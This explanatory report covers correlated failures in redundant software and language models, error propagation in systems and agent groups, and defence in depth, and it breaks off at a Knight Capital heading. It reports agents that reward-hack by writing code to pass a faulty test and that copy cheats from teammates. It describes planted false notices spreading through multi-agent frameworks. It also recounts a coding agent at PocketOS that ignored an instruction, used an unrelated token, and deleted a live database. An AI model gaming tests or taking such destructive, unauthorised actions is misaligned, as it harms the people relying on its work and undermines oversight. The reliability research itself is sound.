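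The strongest evidence against the critics was a NASA-led repeat of the experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities. Its results also contradicted the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in it. A better development process might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no data showing that it did.

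Voting reduced failures about 17-fold in Knight and Leveson's data, and they never concluded that it was useless. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 tests in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged about 1 failure in a million. The gain from voting was therefore large, but far less than the several-hundredfold gain that independence would have given.

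That gap matters most where reliability requirements are strictest. Critical systems on airliners must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that two versions of a program fail independently at that level. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so testers cannot run the versions long enough to measure how often they fail together.

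### The same experiment with coding agents

N versions of a program cost roughly N times as much as one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026), which largely confined the method to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents with 23 different models and obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the entry tests.

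Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. This fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

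Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the method is useful, but one very bad program accounts for over half of the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program, which more testing might have eliminated.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on a wider range of 224 problems. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a vote among three programs 90%, and a vote among five 91%. Voting achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% of it when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on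 unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value, where a second program would be most useful.

### How often language models agree when wrong

The same pattern appears outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

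| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. The random baseline makes the agreement look more striking than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, including to people. Whatever the cause, a vote among models can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

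To express what correlation costs, researchers often convert a panel of k models into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It found a ρ of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6.

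All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item, and the panel's majority would have been right about 94% of the time. The majority was actually right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The items were often ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But human annotators had 5.8 effective votes, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the result.

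A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together were right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and finds that giving each attempt a different strategy did not help.

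Some newer evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models check agents' work against written requirements. On average, two models' errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. One model, for example, was consistently strict and treated optional requirements as compulsory. But low overlap does not prove that errors are independent. If two models each err independently on 30% of items, both will be wrong on about 18% of the items that at least one gets wrong.

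### Using one model to check another

A checking model can miss an error because it makes the same one. Suppose two models each answer 10% of four-choice questions wrongly, and a company accepts an answer when they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on a third of those, so the company would miss 1 in 30 of the first model's errors. If both were instead wrong on 5% of questions, and agreed on 60% of those, as in Kim and colleagues' Helm data, they would share a wrong answer on 3% of questions. The company would then miss 3 in 10 of the first model's errors.

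The same effect distorts scores when one model grades others. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a different model as the grader therefore does not remove the bias if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

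The checker's ability also matters. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), other models acting as reviewers found 35% to 58% of factual errors, depending on the model. A weak model from a rival company may be more independent but still catch fewer errors.

A second model is better suited to stopping an action than to approving one, because disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models give different refund amounts, at least one is wrong, and the retailer can hold the refund until a person looks at it. But two models can also agree and both be wrong. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

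### What diversity costs

Even when the extra programs are easy to write, somebody has to maintain them and make every rule change in all of them. The system also needs a test for whether two answers count as the same. Two correct programs can round differently, so Knight and Leveson gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers. Designers sometimes make comparison easier by specifying the intermediate steps, but this also makes the programs more alike. Every added part can also fail, so Knight and Leveson warn that redundancy can make a system less reliable overall.

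The money might do more good if a company spent it on testing one program more thoroughly, though Knight and Leveson noted in their reply that almost no experiment had compared the two approaches. A company that chooses diversity should measure how often the candidates fail together instead of assuming that models with different names make different errors. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, errors overlapped far less in some pairs of models than in others. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes choosing each new member of a panel by how much information it adds, so a slightly weaker model can be a better choice than a strong one that repeats the others' mistakes.

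For the retailer, a second calculation that blocks 3 of the 5 wrong refunds saves $120 a day, or about $44,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build and $30,000 a year to run, it takes about seven years to pay for itself. Staff will also have to settle disagreements between the two calculations, about 20 a day if each is independently wrong on 10 refunds a day.

The case for a second calculation is much stronger for systematic errors. A wrong price list costs the retailer about $83,000 an hour before any recovery, so a second calculation that stops this would pay for itself in little over an hour. But it can stop the error only if it gets its prices from somewhere else, such as customers' receipts. Two programs by different teams, or two models from different companies, will calculate the same wrong refund if both read the same wrong price list.

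## Error propagation gain: whether an error grows or dies out

An error can spread when one program's output becomes another's input, though programs can also make the same error without communicating. The error propagation gain is the average number of errors that one error produces at the next step. For an error with a size, such as an overcharge, the gain is the average factor by which that size changes at each step.

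Suppose the retailer's agent looks up similar past refunds before deciding on a new one, so a wrong refund can serve as a precedent. If every two wrong refunds lead directly to one more, the gain is 0.5.

Epidemiologists call this quantity the reproduction number, and nuclear engineers call it the multiplication factor. In electronics, gain is the ratio of an amplifier's output signal to its input signal. Researchers who study AI agents often write about "error amplification", but some mean the ratio of final to initial errors, some mean a ratio of failure rates, and some mean an amount of extra work.

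### Below 1 and above 1

In a chain, where each step passes its result to the next, the gains multiply. Suppose a sales forecast is $1,000 too high and goes through five more calculations. If each has a gain of 0.8, the error shrinks to about $330 (0.8^5 × $1,000). If each has a gain of 1.2, it grows to about $2,500. One strongly damping step can make up for several that amplify. For example, four steps with a gain of 1.2 and one with a gain of 0.4 reduce the error to about $830.

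Errors can also branch, with one causing several, each of which may cause more. Mathematicians call this a branching process. If the gain g is below 1, one error leads on average to this many errors in all, including itself:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

The table applies this to the retailer, whose scattered errors cost $200 a day if none of them spreads.

| Gain | Errors in all for each original error | Daily loss |
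|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $400 |
| 0.8 | 5 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $2,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | $20,000 |

Small changes in the gain matter most when it is near 1. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents a sixth of the errors, while lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 prevents half.

At a gain of 1, each generation of errors is on average as large as the last, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, errors multiply until they run out of things to affect or somebody stops them. With a gain of 1.2 and one step a minute, a single error produces a generation of about 56,000 errors an hour later. Late detection is therefore far more damaging above 1 than below it, because below 1 the average total stays finite even if nobody notices the errors.

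The gain is an average, and some errors spread much further than others. Suppose each error has a 60% chance of causing two more and otherwise causes none, so that the gain is 1.2. Two thirds of errors will still die out by themselves. An operator who has seen three errors all die out has little reason to feel safe, because that happens 30% of the time even in this system. If the chance is 45% instead, the gain is 0.9 and every error eventually dies out. More than half of errors then cause no others, but the average chain still contains 10 errors, counting the first, because a few chains run to hundreds.

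### Error permeability

Engineers can measure how errors spread inside a program by injecting some and counting how many get through. Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2001), in *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, defined the error permeability of a module, a self-contained part of a program:

permeability = the probability of an error in a given output, if there is an error in a given input

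Hiller and colleagues measured error propagation in software that stops aircraft on short runways. The aircraft catches a cable, which unwinds from a drum. A sensor produces pulses as the drum turns, and the software uses them to calculate how much brake pressure to apply. The researchers flipped single bits in the software modules' inputs, 4,000 times for each input, and compared each run with an error-free one.

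To find the chance that an error takes a particular route through the program, they multiplied the permeabilities along it:

| Step | Permeability |
|---|---|
| Sensor pulses to total pulse count | 0.480 |
| Total pulse count to target pressure | 0.477 |
| Target pressure to adjusted pressure | 0.884 |
| Adjusted pressure to brake valve | 0.860 |
| Whole route | 0.174 |

About 17% of errors in the sensor pulses would therefore reach the valve this way. The multiplication assumes that an error's chance of passing through a module does not depend on how it reached that module.

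A permeability cannot exceed 1 because it is a probability, but a gain can, since one wrong input can corrupt several outputs. An error in the total pulse count corrupted the target pressure 47.7% of the time and the record of which checkpoint the aircraft had reached 79.1% of the time. Adding the two gives an average of 1.27 wrong outputs for each wrong input.

Based on these measurements, Hiller and colleagues recommended putting recovery mechanisms at the target pressure and the adjusted pressure, because every route that carried errors to the valve went through them. They concluded that a check on the program's reading of the actual brake pressure was not worth adding, even though an error there had a 92% chance of corrupting the next calculation and they had already found that a check could catch such errors with very high probability. Their reason was that none of the errors they injected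 into the pressure sensor's signal reached the reading.

A mediocre check that many errors reach can stop more errors than an excellent check that few reach. For example, a check that catches 70% of the errors that reach it will stop 35% of all errors if half of them reach it, while one that catches 99% will stop only about 1% of all errors if 1% of them reach it.

Permeability does not measure harm, and a rare error may be the most harmful. A module with a permeability of zero can also store an error that doesn't appear in its output. Measured permeability also depends on the type of error. A flipped bit might turn a price of $40 into $32,808, which a later step can easily reject, but a price from last year's list looks normal.

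### Retries under overload

Permeability treats the chance of spreading as fixed. In an overloaded system, it rises as more things go wrong.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers send 800. Their software tries each request up to three times. While the server has spare capacity, a request that fails by chance will probably succeed on the second try without disturbing any others, so the gain is close to zero.

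Then a network fault makes every request fail for ten seconds, and retries push the load towards 2,400 requests a second. When the network recovers, the server is overloaded. Requests wait so long that customers' software gives up on many of them, but the server still processes the abandoned ones. If this wastes half its capacity, only 500 requests a second succeed. The rest fail, and retries keep the load at about 1,800 a second. Each retry now takes the place of another request, which fails and produces more retries.

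The server handled 800 requests a second easily before the fault, but it cannot recover by itself until demand falls below about 570. Without retries, the load would have dropped back to 800 and the backlog would have cleared.

Bronson and colleagues called this kind of failure metastable in 2021. A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Fixing the network does not help, because the network is already working. Operators have to break the loop by turning away requests or switching off retries. Google faced a similar loop in June 2025, when servers that were restarting overloaded the database they all read from.

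Retries also multiply through layers of services. If each of four services in a chain tries each call three times, one click can cause 3^4, or 81, calls to the database at the bottom.

### Blackouts

Power grids have a similar feedback. When a transmission line fails, its current shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail too. Ian Dobson and other researchers estimate the gain from utilities' outage records. They treat outages that happen close together as one cascade, split each cascade into generations by time, and divide the number of outages in each generation by the number in the one before.

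Suppose the records contain 1,000 initial outages, followed by 200 in the second generation, 80 in the third and 40 in the fourth. The gain rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and then to 0.5. Dobson found the same kind of rise in a US utility's records in a 2012 analysis. The rise makes physical sense because every lost line leaves the others with more power to carry.

A single average gain obscures the rise across generations. In the example, the average gain is 0.24, which correctly gives about 1.3 outages per cascade. But a constant gain of 0.24 would produce only 14 outages in the fourth generation instead of 40, making long cascades look much rarer than they are. The method can also overestimate propagation. If a storm brings down two lines a few minutes apart, the method may count the second outage as a consequence of the first.

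### A false notice among agents

AI agents that work in groups can pass each other false statements as easily as true ones. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested this in six popular frameworks for building such groups. They put an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did. Having some agents review the others' work did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

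How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the rest, Xie and colleagues found that a falsehood planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

They also derived a rule for when a falsehood will spread at first. In each round, the number of agents that hold it changes by roughly this factor:

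growth per round = 1 − δ + β × ρ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the falsehood from one message, δ is the chance that an agent that holds it drops it, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads messages from four others, ρ is 4. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, the factor 1 − δ + βρ is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, and the falsehood spreads. If each agent reads only two others, the factor is 0.9, and the falsehood dies out.

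In the models that best fitted the tests, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the falsehood once they had adopted it. In a one-way chain, a falsehood can travel from the first agent to the last, because each agent has to pass it on only once. The rule still predicts that the falsehood will fade, because ρ is zero in such a chain.

A notice in an agent's instructions carries more authority than an ordinary mistake. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as a normal message, and it corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every setting. When they presented the claim as company policy, it corrupted 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The gain therefore depends heavily on how credible an error looks, so a single number for a group of agents can be misleading.

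### The spread of cheating

Agents also copy each other's behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The rules prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

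Agents could see code that their teammates submitted. When none of that code contained a cheat, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it included a cheat that the automatic check had accepted.

Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. When the honest agents planted alongside it stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. That growth of about 40% a round suggests a gain of 1.4. But the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the agents that cheated in the first round could not have copied it, and some of the later growth probably had other causes too. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did after seeing an empty record.

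The spread also had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The result depends on the model, and most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a network of such agents might have a gain near zero.

### What "17 times" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks. It reported an error amplification of 17.2 for groups whose members work separately and whose results are combined at the end, and 4.4 for groups with a coordinator that checks the results. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, and are not failure rates.

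The actual failure rates differed much less. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks on average, so no group could have failed twice as often. Groups that worked separately failed on 63%, or 1.2 times as many, and groups with a coordinator failed on 54%. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups, the amplification figure had no significant effect on performance. The results support having someone or something check the work before it is combined, but they do not show that errors multiply 17-fold without such a check.

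*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) repeats the two figures alongside a theorem about a different quantity, the chance that a whole job fails. If n agents do separate parts of a job and any mistake ruins the whole, the job fails at most n times as often as one agent's part. With ten agents that each err 1% of the time, the job fails 9.6% of the time, or 2.5% if a coordinator catches three quarters of the mistakes. No error causes another in this example, so the gain is zero, but more agents can still mean more failures because each one adds a chance of a mistake.

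### Chains that reduce errors

Passing work from one model to the next can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues had three models revise an answer in turn and scored each version from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. The average score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third, equivalent to a gain of 0.8 per step.

However, the same model always came first in these runs, and the most reliable one always came third, so a better writer at the end could explain some of the fall. A smaller comparison varied the order of the models, which helps to separate that effect from the effect of revision. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote the first version, but about 0.33 when it revised the other two models' work. Since the average fell by about a fifth with the same model, revision probably does help, though by less than the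 headline figure.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026) found that groups of agents absorb many errors that start with one agent. They planted errors in questions that required several pieces of evidence. An error given to one agent lowered the accuracy of the final answer by 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same error given to every agent lowered it by 16 to 27. An error in shared information reaches every agent without having to spread, and no agent has a correct version to compare it with.

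They also developed a method, REPA, to predict how far an error will travel. They ran each task with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. REPA estimates each agent's response from these measurements and combines the responses along the workflow, much as Hiller and colleagues multiplied permeabilities.

REPA was good at ranking situations by how strongly the error affected the final answer. Its predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, where 1 is a perfect match. A regression that predicted the final answer from the planted error, without data on the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.23 versus 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is therefore better suited to deciding where to put a check than to estimating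 a loss.

A repair test supports that use. Yu, Lu and colleagues disabled parts of several workflows, which cut accuracy to about 17%. Restoring the instructions of one agent, chosen with REPA, raised it to about 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. The tests used open-weight Qwen models, and another AI model scored the changes, so the numbers may not carry over to stronger agents.

### Checks between steps

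A check between two steps multiplies the gain by the share of errors it lets through. If the gain is 1.2 and the check stops 30% of errors, the new gain is 0.84. Each original error then leads to a total of about 6 errors, including itself, instead of a number that grows without limit. If the check stops 60%, the total falls to about 2. A check that misses most errors can therefore still prevent a runaway cascade, provided it brings the gain below 1.

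The check has to detect the error and also stop it from reaching the next step. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits agents' messages into separate claims and compares each claim with ones it has already confirmed. It returns contradicted claims to the sender to rewrite, and after a fixed number of attempts it removes any that are still contradicted. In its strictest setting, the layer kept a planted falsehood out of the final result in 94% of runs on average. A version that detected false claims but did not block them kept the falsehood out in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% without any defence.

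In Vaid's study, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record. After seeing it there, 34% of agents cheated anyway. Removing rejected work from the record might prevent this, though Vaid did not test it.

### Retry limits and circuit breakers

Software can wait longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. Randomizing the waits also helps. If 10,000 programs lose their connection together and each retries after exactly one second, they will all retry at once. Spreading the retries randomly over ten seconds reduces the load to about 1,000 per second.

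Spacing out retries helps with a brief surge, but it only postpones them. Under lasting overload, limiting their number works better. If the operator of the overloaded server allows retries to add at most 10% to normal traffic, the load is at most 880 requests a second. That is below the server's capacity, so the server recovers as soon as the network does.

A software circuit breaker goes further, cutting off calls to a failing service much as an electrical breaker cuts off current. It has three states:

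| State | What happens to a call | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through as usual | Opens when too many recent calls have failed |
| Open | It fails immediately, without reaching the service | Becomes half-open after a set wait |
| Half-open | A few test calls go through | Closes if they succeed, opens again if they fail |

While the breaker is open, the failing service can clear its backlog, and the programs that call it do not tie up resources waiting for replies. The half-open state keeps all the traffic from returning at once and causing another overload.

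### Trading halts

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers against a different feedback loop. When prices fall, some investors have to sell to repay loans, and some trading programs sell automatically, which pushes prices lower. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall stops trading for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

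During the crash of 6 May 2010, an automatic rule paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for only five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can know what would have happened without it.

A trading halt can also raise the gain. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the two limits were close together, investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the market closed. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

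### When damping blocks corrections

The same connections that carry errors also carry corrections. Retries, for example, correct random failures. If 1% of requests fail by chance, three attempts reduce the failure rate to one in a million. Banning retries would prevent the overload but leave customers with the 1% failure rate. A 10% limit preserves most of the benefit, because retries normally add only about 1% to traffic and the limit has no effect until something is badly wrong.

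Circuit breakers do more damage when they cover too much. Suppose one of a service's 20 cells fails, and 5% of requests fail with it. If a single breaker covers the whole service and opens at a 5% failure rate, it also cuts off the other 95% of customers, whose requests would have succeeded. A separate breaker for each cell would cut off only the failed cell.

Trading halts, which are meant to prevent extreme prices, can similarly keep out traders who would correct them. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is too cheap and sell the other. With many of the shares and funds halted, traders could not do this reliably, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

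Xie and colleagues measured the downside directly for AI agents by counting the runs whose result was both usable and free of the falsehood.

| Defence | Free of the falsehood | Free of it and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% |
| A filter that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% |
| A guard that restricts which agent acts next | 76% | 16% |
| Claim-by-claim checks, lightest setting | 89% | 88% |
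| Claim-by-claim checks, strictest setting | 94% | 93% |

The filter and the guard look effective in the first column mostly because they prevented the group from finishing. The claim-by-claim checks removed the false claim and let the rest of the message through. They were slower and used more computation, and the strictest setting used about 2.7 times as much text per usable result as the lightest. Xie and colleagues designed both the checks and the tests, and gave the checks a store of facts to compare claims with. If a company's reference facts were wrong, the checks would block corrections from agents that had noticed the error.

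Revision can lose good material even when nothing blocks the revision. In the three-model chains, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while unsupported claims became less common. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one version to the next and found that 35% were corrected, 7% got worse and 11% disappeared. In 4% of cases, a model removed or distorted something that had been true. An answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so a falling error score can partly reflect lost information.

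Isolating the agents in Vaid's networks would have stopped cheating from spreading, but it would also have stopped the warnings. When honest agents posted messages that the test was faulty, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not say whether the cheat had passed, but 82% did if the record showed that the check had accepted it. Vaid therefore recommends that warnings reach the team before the system accepts any work, and that the system accept code only after hidden tests. An audit note that later reversed an acceptance also helped, but 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%.

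## Several buffers at once: shared causes, speed and lost margin

Most systems have several buffers because any one can fail. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. It protects less if the buffers tend to fail together.

### The argument for layers

The usual argument assumes that every layer of protection fails some of the time, that harm happens only if all the layers fail on the same occasion, and that the layers fail independently, so one failure does not make another more likely. If all three assumptions are true, the chance of harm is the product of the layers' failure rates.

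Engineers at refineries and chemical plants use this reasoning in a method called layers of protection analysis, or LOPA. They estimate how often a trigger occurs and multiply that by the chance that each layer fails. Suppose the controls that fill a fuel tank fail once in ten years, and three layers, each of which fails 10% of the time, stand between that and an explosion:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 explosions a year, or one in 10,000 years

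*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states the same product in general form for attacks on AI systems, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies it to AI safety. One technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, while ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion.

Such tiny numbers depend almost entirely on independence. Suppose one shared cause, such as a power cut, defeats all three of the tank's layers in 1% of cases. The rate becomes:

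0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.0011 explosions a year

That is one in about 900 years, or eleven times as often. A fourth layer that also fails 10% of the time may or may not help:

| Layers | Explosions a year |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.0001 |
| Three, with a shared cause that defeats all of them 1% of the time | 0.0011 |
| Four, all exposed to the shared cause | 0.0010 |
| Four, with the new one immune to the shared cause | 0.0001 |

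The new layer adds almost no protection if the power cut that disables the existing layers disables it too, but it improves protection tenfold if it keeps working. Nobody can tell which of these is true from the layer's own failure rate.

The premise that harm requires every layer to fail can also be false, because a protection sometimes causes damage itself, as a badly chosen rollback can.

### Nearly separate layers

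In December 2005 a petrol tank overfilled at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded. Operators of similar depots later sent the safety regulator studies that used Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA). *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examines seven of these studies in detail. In some, the analysts split a trigger into several parts and assumed that the parts were independent, which could make the trigger look unrealistically rare.

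Later studies had the same problem. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes a study in which two operators each measured the level in a tank. The study gave each operator an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two rates to get one in a million. But people who work together at one site tend to rely on each other, and official guidance warned that a second check might not reduce the error rate much. If the second operator accepts half of the first one's wrong readings, the pair fails at least once in 2,000 readings. Specialists at the regulator also considered 1 in 1,000 very low even for one operator.

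Equipment can have the same problem. Chambers and Pearson point out that a separate alarm is not an independent layer if the operator who missed the first warning has to respond to it, or if both layers have to close the same valve. Suppose two alarm systems have separate sensors that each fail 5% of the time, and a shared valve that also fails 5% of the time. Each system fails in almost 10% of cases, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of about 1%. Because a valve failure disables both systems, the actual rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05², or 5.2%.

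Ignoring the second alarm would err in the other direction, since it would leave the estimate at 10%. *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* makes this point about partly dependent layers in general. The usual remedy is a fault tree, a diagram that breaks each layer into its parts. AIChE's *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) recommends one when layers share components. Drawing one requires finding the shared parts. Stack (2008), in *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent*, lists the common ones: utilities such as electricity or cooling water, instrument components, and a location where one fire could reach everything.

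In automated systems, the shared part is more likely to be a credential, a settings service or an AI model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers a company that uses one family of models to write its software, defend it and test it. A flaw that these models tend to miss can pass all three stages, even though each stage has its own team of agents.

### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells booking management software to car rental companies. The founder, Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment when a credential did not match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at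 Railway, the company that hosted the database.

The agent needed a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete the volume that held the live data. The agent did so with a single command, which Crane says took 9 seconds.

PocketOS had at least six protections that might have helped, and only the last one worked:

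| Protection | What happened |
|---|---|
| An instruction not to run destructive commands unasked | The agent ran one anyway |
| A staging environment separate from the live one | The token worked in both |
| Tokens with narrower access | This one covered the whole account |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | It applied on Railway's website, but not to commands sent by software |
| Backups of the volume | They disappeared from view along with the volume |
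| Railway's off-site disaster backups | They survived |

The token explains most of the entries in the table. With it, the agent could reach the live data from a staging task, use the route that had no delay, and remove the ordinary backups with the same command. If four protections each failed independently 10% of the time, all four would fail together once in 10,000 attempts, but here they all failed as soon as the agent used the token.

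The published accounts disagree on several points, including whether Railway's tokens could be limited to one environment. Crane wrote that they could not. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts can be partly right. Apart from a separate system for third-party apps, Abdelwahab describes no way to limit a token to one type of action, such as managing web addresses, so a token for the live project might still have been able to delete its database.

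Crane concluded that the backups were gone, citing a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. But Abdelwahab says the command made them look unavailable. Neither says exactly which copy Railway used for the recovery.

When Crane first wrote, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and after more than 30 hours, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything newer. Railway had restored the data by Sunday, according to both sides in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

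Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. But it came about two days after the deletion, and Crane had posted a public appeal to Cooper within ten minutes. On the Saturday in between, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. The deletion was detected almost immediately, so nearly all the harm came from the delay in recovery.

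Railway had some warning. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same command and asked whether Railway had a copy (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made on the website. The employee did not mention disaster backups. If the employee did not know about the backups or could not use them, they gave ordinary customers little protection.

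Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software and also delayed the deletion of backups. But its disaster backups could not undo a deletion made inside a database whose volume was still intact, according to an answer on Railway's forum to docrocket-mad, who asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A similar accident with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 ended worse than the one at PocketOS. The agent mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*.

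### Knight Capital

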